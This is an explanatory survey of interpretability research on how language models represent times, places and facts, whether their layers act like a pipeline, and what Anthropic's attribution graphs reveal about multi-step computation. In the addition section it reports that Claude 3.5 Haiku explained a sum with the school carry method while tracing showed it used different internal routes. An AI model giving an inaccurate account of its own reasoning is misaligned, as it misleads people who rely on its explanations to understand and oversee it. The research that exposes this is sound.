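This result gives the dot products but not the shape that the vectors form. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derive the shape for words that refer to times and places. They start from an earlier finding that word2vec-like models learn the strongest eigenvectors of a matrix very close to the PMI matrix. They observe that how often two months occur together depends mostly on how far apart the months are in the year. If it depends only on that, the eigenvectors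 are waves that repeat over the year, and the strongest two put the months on a circle.

For example, suppose the matrix entry is 1 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite ones. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) have these dot products, and they lie a quarter turn apart on a circle.

Years don't wrap around, so the theory predicts an open curve for them. For American states, it predicts components that vary gradually across the map. Karkada and colleagues found that these predictions agree well with word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and with vectors inside large language models, although their proofs cover only word embeddings. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends this approach to other kinds of symmetry, and *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) extends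 it to hierarchies, such as the one that places "dog" under "animal".

Karkada and colleagues took a co-occurrence matrix covering 25,000 words, deleted every entry that paired two months, and then computed embeddings with 1,000 numbers per word. The months still formed a circle in the correct order (the test excluded "May" because it has other meanings). The order can be recovered from the remaining entries because "ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and many other words are seasonal too. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help. A strict lookup table would return nothing for a pair of months after this deletion, because it never combines its other entries to fill a gap.

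### Does a model use the geometry it has?

Karkada and colleagues cite two findings of similar shapes in large language models. Engels and colleagues found days and months arranged on circles, and Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2023 that linear probes could read the latitude and longitude of places and the dates of events. A linear probe computes each coordinate as a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector. According to the theory, a probe should work with only a few of the strongest components, because those vary slowly across the map, and adding more should make the reading more precise.

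Karkada and colleagues could also read dates from plain word embeddings in this way. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that a model has learned more about time or geography than word-pair counts contain. Large models do go further in one respect, because they use context. When a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the months form a better circle in later layers.

A model that represents the months as a circle could find the month six months after August by moving halfway around it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-8B does this. They found the circle at the position of the month's name, but the model doesn't seem to use it for the calculation. Instead, it adds 6 to August's number, 8, to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

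The model combines the two inputs in the feed-forward block of layer 18, at the last token of the question. Probes couldn't reliably find a circle of months at that position until layers 22 to 25. Feucht and colleagues took the part of the activations that carries the sum in "6+8=" and pasted it into questions about months. The model answered "February" about as often as it normally answers such questions correctly. When they pasted from questions about months into additions, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60 per cent of the time, and never a month.

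The two accounts also predict different mistakes. A model that moves around a circle of months should make no more errors on questions that pass December than on others, whereas one that adds first must take an extra step to convert any sum above 12. Most of Llama's errors on offsets of up to a year came from questions that run past the end of the year. For longer offsets, the model often computed the correct sum (30 for twenty months after October) even when its answer was wrong.

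The calculation does use a geometry, but it is one for numbers. Activations in layer 18 represent the sum as positions on several circles, including ones that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. The position on the circle that repeats every 10 gives the last digit. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's total, that compute these positions for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. When they changed the positions, the model's answers changed as expected, but only if the change was ten times as strong as the normal signal.

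### Facts as parts of the subject's vector

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a subject's vector is made up of blocks, one for each relation, and that each block holds a code for the answer. The vector for an invented physicist, Clara Brandt, might have one block for her birthplace, Leipzig, and another for her occupation. In this theory, the feed-forward layer only selects the block needed to answer the question and contains no facts about her. A neuron could do this with the formula for recognising "Michael Jordan", if one input stands for an entry in the block and the other for whether the question concerns that block's relation. But here the same few neurons serve every subject.

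Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can store R facts about each of N subjects with vectors of length 6R log(N) + 1, so each doubling of the number of subjects adds the same number of entries to each vector. The facts are stored in the embedding matrix instead of the feed-forward layer. Total storage is not much smaller than in an associative memory, because every subject needs its own vector.

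This makes the theory more like a lookup table than its name suggests, since each subject has a row and each relation has its own section of the row. The geometry also differs from that of the railway network, where the arrangement contains relationships that weren't stated in any training example. Ravfogel and colleagues use random facts, so one fact can't be inferred from another.

They trained one-layer transformers on facts about 4,096 subjects to see whether training finds such a solution. With 16 relations, the models learned every fact using vectors of 128 numbers, but needed vectors of 512 if the embeddings stayed frozen at random values. Linear maps could recover each answer from the learned embeddings almost perfectly.

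In the strongest test, they froze a trained model, invented a new set of random facts, and used those linear maps to compute new subject vectors that encoded them. The frozen feed-forward layer then gave correct answers to many questions about the new facts, which a layer that had only memorised the old facts couldn't have done.

The evidence from real language models is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on five models to turn a subject's vector directly into the answer's row in the unembedding matrix. Hernandez and colleagues had not found answers encoded in this form, but they had used only a few examples of each relation. On T-REx, a collection of facts from Wikipedia, Ravfogel and colleagues tested three of the models on facts each one could recall. The probes ranked the answer's first token highest in 53 to 55 per cent of cases, compared with 14 to 18 per cent for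 always giving the most common answer. They worked best on vectors from about three quarters of the way through the model and less well on the raw embeddings.

So if real models use such vectors, they seem to build them up over many layers, as Geva and colleagues describe for recall. But the probes show only that the answers are present. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that they have causal evidence for the selecting mechanism only in their small models.

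### Spill-over and false associations

If memorised associations form a geometry, edits and errors should follow patterns that a strict lookup table would not predict. If an item's position reflects all its connections, moving it to change one connection also changes its distance from everything else. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that this makes facts harder to edit. They cite *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, in which a toy model was difficult to edit when it had memorised items arranged in a cycle.

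However, spill-over alone doesn't prove that a memory is geometric. ROME treats a layer as an associative memory, and its edits also affect other subjects whose keys overlap with the edited one. The damage should follow accidental overlaps between keys if the memory is associative, and real connections between the items if it is geometric. In GPT-2 XL, ROME's edits did little harm to facts about similar subjects, which suggests that any geometry there didn't link facts tightly enough for every edit to spread.

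Geometric memories should also produce false associations. Two chemists who never met might have similar vectors because they worked with the same people, and a model could then treat them as collaborators. In the railway network, this kind of similarity led to correct answers because stops with similar vectors were on the same line. The vectors alone don't show which associations came from the training data and which are by-products of the arrangement.

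Errors may be a better way to tell the two kinds of memory apart. When Ravfogel and colleagues made the vectors too short to hold all the facts, 78 to 84 per cent of the errors were answers to a different question about the same subject, compared with 0.37 per cent expected by chance. They also compared two models that were both right about 57 per cent of the time. Such mix-ups made up 84 per cent of the errors in the model with learned embeddings and 39 per cent in the model with frozen ones. Nobody has yet used this comparison to find out which kind of memory produces the factual errors of a large language model.

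## Do the layers work like the stages of a pipeline?

In several of the findings so far, one step happens in earlier layers than another. Models add information about a subject before they extract an answer from that information, and Llama-3.1-8B computes a sum before it converts the sum to a month. For the layers to work like a pipeline, each stage must also do one job, in the same layers for every input, and need the output of the stage before it.

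### BERT and the classical order

Older programs for analysing language often consisted of separate modules. The first labelled each word's part of speech and the next parsed the sentence. Others found names, worked out who did what to whom (semantic roles), and decided which expressions referred to the same person or thing (coreference). In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) asked whether BERT goes through these steps in the same order. BERT learns to fill in hidden words rather than write text, and its attention can use the words on both sides.

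Tenney and colleagues kept BERT's weights fixed and trained probes for eight tasks. Each probe received BERT's vectors for only one or two stretches of a sentence. For example, a probe might receive the vectors for "Pierre Vinken" and "join" in "Pierre Vinken, 61 years old, will join the board", and have to label Vinken's role in the joining. Any information about the rest of the sentence had to come from the vectors BERT produced for those stretches.

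They calculated two statistics for each task. For the first, the probe used a weighted average of all the layers and learned the weights s_l during training. The average layer number under these weights,

Σ_l l · s_l

is high if the probe relies mainly on later layers. For the second, they started with the embeddings alone, made one more layer available at a time, and recorded how much each layer l improved the probe's score. With Δ_l for this gain, the expected layer is

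Σ_l l · Δ_l / Σ_l Δ_l

Suppose a probe scores 60 per cent with only the embeddings, 80 per cent when layer 1 is added and 90 per cent when layer 2 is added, and later layers add nothing. The gains are 20 and 10 points, so the expected layer is (1 × 20 + 2 × 10) / 30, or about 1.3.

Both statistics gave the same broad order: parts of speech, phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles, then coreference. The order and the relative depth of each task were about the same in the 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT.

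The details look less like a pipeline. Information about grammar was concentrated in a few layers, but for two of the tasks about meaning, the weights were spread almost evenly and the probes kept improving through nearly the whole network. The two statistics were also highest in different layers. In the 24-layer model, the probes improved most in layers 1 to 7 for many tasks, while the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues' explanation is that shallow cues are enough to guess the answer to many examples in the early layers, and only the difficult ones need more layers.

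In single sentences, the order could even reverse. One of their examples begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", and BERT first represented "toronto" as a city. According to a poster by Tenney and colleagues, by layer 2 or 3 the probe for semantic roles had identified Toronto as the thing that got smoked. Between layers 3 and 7, the probe for names switched from a place to an organisation, in this case a sports team. In a strict pipeline, the stage that classifies names would have finished before the stage for roles began, and it could not revise its answer later.

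### Is the order real?

De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, found roughly the same order in a Dutch version of BERT and in a version trained on 104 languages. They also looked more closely at parts of speech, supposedly the first stage. For each model, they trained one probe on the embeddings and one on each of the 12 layers, making 26 in all. All 26 probes were right for 85 per cent of the tokens, so they studied the other 1,720.

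Recognition changed differently across the layers for different parts of speech. Recognition of nouns improved quickly and then stayed fairly stable, while recognition of verbs kept improving for more layers. Adjectives and adverbs became harder to recognise in later layers, and the probes confused nouns with adjectives much more often in the second half of the network than in the first. A probe's average score for parts of speech has a peak, but the average combines these different trends, so the peak doesn't mark a single stage that they all share.

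A more basic objection is that the order may reflect the examples rather than the tasks. A probe for names can often work with two or three adjacent words, while a grammatical dependency may link words at opposite ends of a sentence. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, measured the distance from the first word a label concerns to the last. For four of their seven tasks, including coreference and semantic roles, the expected layer clearly rose when they allowed longer distances.

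The following invented numbers show how this can reverse an order.

| | Expected layer, short distances | Expected layer, long distances | Share of long distances | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 2 | 5 | 90% | 4.7 |
| Names | 3 | 6 | 10% | 3.3 |

Dependencies come a layer earlier than names at both short and long distances. They seem to come later on average only because most of the dependency examples are long. Slobodkin and colleagues found that this reversal could happen with the real probes for these two tasks. They could produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks by choosing different mixtures of distances for each task.

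They reproduced Tenney and colleagues' results and dispute only the conclusion. Seven tasks can be ranked in 5,040 ways, and many of the 196 rankings require mixtures that nobody would find in ordinary text. For names and dependencies, controlling for distance supports the classical order, in which parsing comes first. But other pairs, such as relation classification and a finer-grained version of semantic roles, have no fixed order when the distances vary.

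Niu, Lu and Penn re-examined the earlier probes in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022). They found the evidence for a pipeline-like separation inconclusive, and said that layer depth alone may not be the best way to explain BERT's structure.

All of these studies used probes. To find out whether layers depend on one another like stages, researchers have to interfere with them.

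### Deleting and swapping layers

A payroll program might add up an employee's hours, multiply the total by the hourly wage, and then deduct tax. If the second stage were removed or swapped with the third, the program would deduct tax from a number of hours instead of from pay.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted one layer at a time, or swapped two neighbouring layers, in eight GPT-2 and Pythia models with between 124 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They tested the models on a million tokens of text. Without retraining, the models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original accuracy in predicting the next token. Models with more layers were more robust. In the middle of the network, swapping two neighbouring layers did less harm than deleting one.

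The first layer was the main exception. Without it, the models spread their probability over many tokens and became useless. Lad and colleagues think it works more like an extension of the embedding than an ordinary layer. This is especially plausible for Pythia, where attention and the feed-forward layer run in parallel, so the first feed-forward layer takes only the current token as input. Swapping the last two layers was similarly destructive in the Pythia models, but the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions.

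The residual stream explains why such damage is survivable. If f(h) and g(h) stand for what two neighbouring layers add to a vector h, then running them in the normal order gives

h + f(h) + g(h + f(h))

and running them in reverse gives

h + g(h) + f(h + g(h))

The results are the same if each layer would add the same vector whether or not the other had already run. Deleting the first layer gives h + g(h), which lacks only f(h) if g does not depend on f(h). Suppose ten layers each independently add 0.5 to the lead of "Rome" over "Paris". Deleting any one reduces the lead from 5 to 4.5, and the model still answers "Rome". In the payroll program, by contrast, each stage replaces its input, so later stages cannot use the earlier data.

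The architecture allows this independence, but training could still have made each layer depend heavily on its neighbour. Lad and colleagues suspect that training instead produces many fairly shallow sub-networks whose contributions are added together, as earlier research suggested for image models with the same kind of additive connections.

Lad and colleagues swapped only neighbouring layers, so their results don't show that layer 5 could be swapped with layer 25. They also tested ordinary text, in which many tokens are easy to predict. Other studies that skipped or rearranged layers found much more damage on mathematical problems, where we would expect a calculation to need its intermediate results.

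### Four stages with fuzzy borders

Lad and colleagues combined these tests with other measurements and proposed that models go through four stages.

| Stage | Rough location | Suggested job | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | first layers | joining neighbouring tokens into words and names | deletion is very damaging, and attention is mostly on nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | until about the middle | building up information about meaning | probes improve, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction |
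| Prediction ensembling | from about the middle | turning that information into likely next tokens | neurons that raise the scores of particular tokens become common |
| Residual sharpening | last layers | removing leftover features and adjusting the model's confidence | neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens outnumber those that raise them |

One piece of evidence for the first stage is an attention head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B that moves information from the earlier pieces of a four-token word to its last piece. DeepSeek's Engram table seems to take over this kind of work.

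In the third stage, the neurons that promote particular tokens are most common about 85 per cent of the way through the network. Lad and colleagues call this stage an ensemble because the neurons seem to work in groups. The researchers trained classifiers on the activity of such neurons in GPT-2 XL to predict whether the next token would be "ing". Classifiers that used several neurons did better than any that used one. Similarly, Geva and colleagues found that in an older model, the summed output of a layer's neurons usually favoured a token that no single neuron favoured.

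In some Pythia models, the probabilities became more spread out in the final layers, as if these layers corrected overconfidence. One might instead expect the model to become steadily more certain in the last stage.

Lad and colleagues present the stages as a hypothesis. They say that the borders between stages are fuzzy, that several stages can take place at once, and that individual tokens may follow a different course from the average. A strict pipeline allows none of this, though the stages do come in a reliable order.

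### The second half of Llama

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) tested larger and newer models, mainly Meta's Llama 3.1 70B but also Alibaba's Qwen 3 models. Most of the results below come from only ten school-level maths problems.

They first compared the length of the vector that each layer adds with the length of the vector already in the stream. This ratio should fall somewhat from layer to layer, because the stream's vector grows as layers add to it. A contribution of length 5 is half as long as a vector of length 10, but only a tenth as long as one of length 50. In Llama, though, the relative contributions stayed fairly constant through the first half of the network and then dropped sharply near the middle, especially those of the attention heads. The relative contributions rose again in the last few layers.

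The direction of the contributions changed at the same point. Before it, most layers in the first half added vectors that pointed partly against the stream's vector, which suggests they were removing information. After it, layers mostly strengthened what was already in the stream. Csordás and colleagues warn that superposition makes this interpretation uncertain.

They then tested which layers depend on which.

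1. They ran a prompt normally and recorded what each layer added.
2. They ran it again with one layer skipped.
3. They measured how much the contribution of every later layer changed, relative to its normal size.

They kept the largest change over all tokens and prompts, so that even a dependence that matters only occasionally would show up. Skipping a layer changed the later layers' contributions considerably if it was in the first half of the model, but much less if it was in the second half. Yet the second-half layers were about as important for the model's output as the others, so they seem to do necessary work without relying much on each other.

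A variant of this test skipped a layer only at the earlier tokens of a prompt and measured the effect only at the later ones. If a late layer computed something at "Colosseum" that later tokens use, skipping the layer there should affect those tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had almost no effect on later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. The logit lens showed that the prediction began to approach its final form at about the same depth. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the first half gathers and combines information, while the second half mostly adjusts the probabilities for the next token.

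This division resembles two stages. But within the second half, the layers mostly make separate small corrections to a shared result, rather than each building on the work of the layer before it. Where one layer did build directly on another, the two were not necessarily close together.

Later work gives some support to *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) follows the same method and also finds that models of different sizes, with different training, underuse their later layers, though it calls for better-validated measures. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports similar behaviour in models trained on proteins instead of text, except in ESM3, where the layers that mattered least were mainly the earliest ones. So not all transformers divide work among their layers as Llama does.

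### Do harder problems use more layers?

If a model solves a problem in steps and each step needs the result of the one before, the later steps must happen in later layers. The model should then use more of the network for harder problems.

Csordás and colleagues tested whether harder questions use deeper layers. They used two sets of questions, one of math problems graded by difficulty and the other of questions that require a known number of facts in succession. For each level of difficulty, they took 20 examples and calculated the average layer number, weighting each layer by how much skipping it affected later tokens. This average did not rise with difficulty.

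They also erased the information at single tokens in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, layer by layer. In an arithmetic problem, every number mattered until about the middle of the network, and hardly any mattered afterwards. A model that worked through the problem from left to right would have needed the last numbers for longer than the first. The result for a question that combined two facts was less clear.

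With twenty examples per level, a small trend could easily go undetected. The average would also not show whether a model does more work within the same layers. Csordás and colleagues note that studies tracing single computations often find mechanisms that span several layers. Their result is evidence against the idea that models generally spread problems with more steps over more layers, but it does not show that models never solve a problem in successive layers.

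Models don't have to behave like this. Csordás and colleagues trained small models (244 million parameters) from scratch on mathematical problems, and in the four examples they examined, later steps of a calculation did use later layers. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) reports some evidence that models also use more layers for harder questions about how family members are related. The evidence was strongest for models whose training was less constrained.

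To find out what large models use their extra layers for, if not extra steps, Csordás and colleagues compared two Qwen 2.5 models, one with 1.5 billion parameters and a much deeper one with 14 billion. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the large model's vectors from the small model's. If the large model used its additional layers for new kinds of work, some layers should have no good counterpart in the small one. Instead, layers at the same relative depth matched best, with the middle of one model corresponding to the middle of the other, much as the tasks in the two versions of BERT sat at the same relative depth.

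They conclude that the deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers and takes smaller steps. That may be too strong, because a linear map can predict most of a vector while missing a small part, which could contain whatever the deeper model does better. The match is still a problem for the pipeline analogy. If each layer were a stage with its own job, a deeper model should have more jobs or some layers with nothing to do.

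### Guess first, refine later

A pipeline produces its answer only at the end, but a model might have a provisional answer at every layer and keep improving it. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) propose an account of this kind, "Guess-then-Refine", in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* They applied the tuned lens to four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters while the models continued Wikipedia passages.

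In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens in more than 75 per cent of cases, compared with about a third in the model's final output. Almost 80 per cent of these early predictions changed by the last layer. Gupta and colleagues argue that when a model has little information about the context, the best strategy is to predict common words like "the".

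This result depends on the lens. With the plain logit lens, Gupta and colleagues found the opposite, with rare tokens dominating the early layers. They trust the tuned lens more because the logit lens is known to decode early layers badly. But the tuned lens is trained to reproduce the model's final output, so when a vector contains almost no information about the next token, the lens does best by predicting a common one. The common-token predictions in early layers might therefore come from the lens rather than the model.

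To test whether the lens had merely learned to predict a token that was common in its training data, Gupta and colleagues trained a new lens in which the token "the" had only a thousandth of its usual influence. "The" was still the second most frequent top prediction in the early layers, which makes that explanation less likely. The result doesn't show that later layers use the early prediction as a guess and revise it. Showing that would require changing the early prediction and observing how the later layers respond.

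Other results fit the idea that some predictions are ready at earlier layers than others. Words like "the" and "of" first became the top prediction around layer 5 on average, and nouns and verbs closer to layer 20. This is partly the same finding, since a lens that starts with common words will be right early whenever the answer is a common word. The result for facts is harder to explain this way. When Pythia-6.9B gave a correct answer of three tokens, the first emerged around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. The earlier tokens in an answer make the later ones easier to predict, as "New York" does for "City".

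The two findings are compatible because Gupta and colleagues measured when the final answer becomes readable, while Csordás and colleagues measured which layers affect later computation. An easy token can be readable at layer 5 even if later layers keep adjusting its probability.

The best evidence for separate phases comes from an experiment that swapped vectors between tasks, without using a lens. Gupta and colleagues gave four models multiple-choice exam questions, with answers from A to D, and replaced the last position's vector with the one from a different task, labeling a text as positive or negative. The model still answered with one of the four letters if they did this in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" if they did it in a late layer. So the set of possible answers reaches the last position somewhere between those layers. The tuned lens located this point well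 in three of the models, but not in Llama3-8B.

### Layers that compensate

When one part of a model is deleted, other parts sometimes compensate, which researchers call self-repair. Anyone interpreting a deletion test has to account for this. Lad and colleagues cite two studies of self-repair, by McGrath and colleagues (2023) and by Rushing and Nanda (2024), and regard it as a sign that models contain parallel paths to the same answer.

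Suppose a layer adds 2 to the lead of "Rome" over "Paris". When the layer is deleted, later layers make up for 70 per cent of the loss, which is about the share in the study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite. The lead then falls by only 0.6, so someone who saw only the final answer would underestimate the layer's normal contribution by 70 per cent.

Even layer normalisation can have this effect. If the stream's vector is (3, 4), rescaling it to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). Deleting the layer that supplied the 4 leaves (3, 0), which rescales to (1, 0). The first entry grows from 0.6 to 1, although no layer has added anything to it.

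Because of self-repair, a model can survive the deletion of a layer even when its layers depend on one another. A later layer that compensates for an earlier one must be responding to its absence, so the two are connected. Conversely, as with DeepSeek's Engram table, a model may fail after a deletion because the remaining layers receive unfamiliar vectors, not because they needed the missing part's result. Lad and colleagues mention this as part of the reason why deleting the first layer is so harmful.

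The first problem affects the skipping test on Llama less because the test measures what the later layers add as well as the final answer. When a layer in the second half was skipped, the later layers' contributions did not change much, so those layers were not compensating strongly. Skipping a layer in the first half did change the later contributions, but the test can't show whether the later layers were compensating or lacked the input they needed.

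### How much order is left?

These tests support a rough order, clearest in the first and last layers. The first layers combine neighbouring tokens, and most models need them. The last layers finalise the probabilities of particular tokens. In between, models gather information before they turn it into a prediction, but the two activities overlap, and their timing varies with the token.

The pipeline analogy therefore works better for layers that are far apart than for adjacent ones. For the Colosseum prompt, we can reasonably expect a model to join the pieces of the name in its first few layers, then add facts about the building, and settle on "Rome" in the second half of its layers. But we have no good reason to expect layer 40 to have a distinct function, or layer 41 to fail without it.

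## What do traced computations show when a task needs several steps?

Skipping layers shows roughly where a model does its work, but not what the steps are. To find the steps, researchers can trace how the model gets from a single prompt to its answer. Anthropic has published two methods for this, attribution graphs in March 2025 and a new kind of lens in July 2026. With each, its researchers found intermediate results that Claude models computed but never wrote down.

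### How to make an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of which features influenced which others on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe how they make one in *Circuit Tracing*.

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features takes its input at one layer, as in an ordinary transcoder, but can help to predict the feed-forward outputs of that layer and every later one. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token.
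2. They put these features in place of the feed-forward layers. The result is a more readable substitute for the model.
3. For the prompt they want to study, they add back everything the features got wrong, as unlabelled "error nodes". They also fix the attention patterns and the scaling factors of layer normalisation at the values they had in the original model. On this prompt, the substitute now gives exactly the original's output.
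4. They calculate how much each active feature contributed to each later one.
5. They keep only the most influential features, usually about a tenth of them, which costs about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained. They then sort these features into groups by hand and label the groups.

Because step 3 fixes so much, the calculation in step 4 is simple. The input to a feature t is a sum,

h_t = Σ_s a_s w_(s→t)

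where a_s is the activation of an earlier feature or other node s, and w_(s→t) is the strength of its connection to t. Suppose a feature that promotes "Austin" receives input from a "Texas" feature with activation 4 and strength 0.5, from a "capital" feature with activation 3 and strength 1, and from an error node that contributes −1. Its input is 2 + 3 − 1 = 4. The graph shows an arrow of size 2 from "Texas" and one of size 3 from "capital", and nobody can say what the −1 stands for.

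The graph describes the substitute, which may work differently from the model. When Ameisen and colleagues tested a small research model with 18 layers, leaving out the easiest prompts, the substitute without error nodes chose the same token as the original on only half of the prompts. They therefore check each graph by intervening in the original model. They turn a group of features down, often to the negative of its normal value, and see whether later features and the answer change as the graph implies. Across many pairs of features, the influence in the graph and the measured effect had a rank correlation of 0.72. The match was reasonably good one layer after an intervention but worsened over the following layers. The graphs also show what information attention moved, but not why a head attended where it did.

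Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The cases can therefore show that a mechanism exists, but not how common it is. Two months later, Anthropic released software for drawing such graphs for openly available models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says the graphs "(partially)" reveal a model's steps.

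### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate others that promote capitals in general, and these combine with the Texas features to produce "Austin". If the model had stored the answer under the whole question, the Texas features would play no part.

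When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for capitals barely changed, and the model named a different state capital. When they suppressed the features that promote naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

They also ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Other swaps also worked, although some that replaced Texas with a place outside the United States needed a stronger intervention.

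The mapping analogy fits the second step well. Some part of the model takes a state and returns its capital, even when the state doesn't match the city in the prompt. But the experiment can't show what kind of function this is, because a table with fifty rows, one per state, would give the same results as a matrix. The swap does rule out the possibility that the answer comes only from a single table entry for the whole question.

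The pipeline analogy is right about the order, since the model must identify Texas before it can use it to find Austin. But the graph also contains a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, which a strict pipeline would not have. The model seems to use the two-step route and the shortcut at the same time, and in the California experiment the output followed the two-step route. Lindsey and colleagues found such parallel routes on almost every prompt they examined.

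### A rhyme chosen in advance

In another prompt, Haiku had to write a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". Its second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated them. The researchers had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

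Suppressing the "rabbit" features led the model to write a line ending in "habit". Lindsey and colleagues also suppressed the features for both words and activated a feature for "green", intervening on one token at a time. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break. The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which helped produce "like".

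To test whether this held more widely, Lindsey and colleagues injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 poems. The new line ended in the injected word 70 per cent of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". This line no longer rhymes, so the experiment shows that the model can write towards a given word but gives little evidence of how it chooses one. One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", which suggests that the injected features represent a meaning as well as a token. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, either because the transcoder missed the others or because the model doesn't always plan.

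The lookup-table analogy fits the step from a sound to candidate words, which is much like using a rhyming dictionary, but it doesn't explain how the candidates then shape the whole line. The pipeline analogy describes the layers that process one token, so it misses how information moves between tokens. In the couplet, the model computes information at the line break and uses it several tokens later, after attention carries it forward.

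### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku adds 36 and 59 using several routes in parallel. One route estimates the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. Another finds the last digit, with features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 leading to a feature for sums ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two results together give the right answer. The estimate can be off by up to four without causing an error.

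The last-digit route contains what Ameisen and colleagues call lookup-table features. Each is active for one combination, such as a 6 and a 9, and promotes answers with the matching last digit. The model needs a step like this because adding up the inputs isn't enough, just as adding up two name vectors isn't enough to recognise "Michael Jordan". A feature that only added up its inputs and was active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would also have to be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4.

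Suppressing the feature for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had kept the rough size but added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91. Suppressing the features for rough size did not affect the last-digit route.

The lookup-table analogy is accurate for one part of how the model adds 36 and 59, a table of last digits with at most a hundred entries, but this doesn't mean the model has stored 36 + 59 = 95 as an entry. Unlike the entries in a simple list of sums, the entry for 6 and 9 is also useful outside arithmetic problems. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the model predicted the year, 1995, which is the volume number plus 1959. When they replaced the entry with the one for 9 and 9,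 the prediction changed to 1998.

When asked how it got 95, Haiku described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer in this conversation and found the same rough-size and last-digit features as before, so Haiku's explanation is not evidence of the method it used. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do sums by a separate process.

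### Tables, heuristics and rotations

Other descriptions of addition in transformers seem to conflict with this one. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112, as hours do after midnight. The model first memorised its training examples. It then gradually developed a general method based on rotation, and became accurate on new sums when training removed the memorised answers.

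The same idea works for last digits. Put the digits 0 to 9 on a dial, 36 degrees apart. The number 36 ends in 6 and sits at 216 degrees, while 59 ends in 9 and sits at 324 degrees. Adding the angles gives 540 degrees, or one and a half turns, and the pointer stops at 180 degrees, which is the 5. A network that stores each angle x as cos x and sin x can add two angles with

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

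and the corresponding formula for the sine. It needs no table of digit pairs.

Kantamneni and Tegmark argued in 2025 that large language models also add by rotation. Ameisen and colleagues report that the pair found components in number vectors for size and for position in cycles of 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Keeping only these components preserved much of the models' accuracy. In 2024, by contrast, Nikankin and colleagues described models' arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each recognise some pattern in the inputs or the result, such as a rough size or a remainder.

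Ameisen and colleagues think their findings broadly agree with both accounts, and most of the apparent conflict comes from describing different things. Kantamneni and Tegmark started from how the model represents numbers, while the other two groups started from the units that process them. A unit that responds to a 6 and a 9 can be built by adding several waves and ignoring any total below a threshold. It looks like a table entry if you list its inputs, and like part of a rotation if you analyse its waves. Some disagreement remains, because Ameisen and colleagues also found important features for numbers that begin with certain digits, such as 9, and waves don't describe these well.

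The findings on the modular network are also consistent with the account of Haiku. The network was trained on only some of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, so a general method was the only way to get the rest right. Haiku could memorize the sums of last digits, because there are only a hundred pairs and ordinary text contains all of them many times. Modular addition also has no equivalent of rough size, which Haiku needs to tell 95 from 85.

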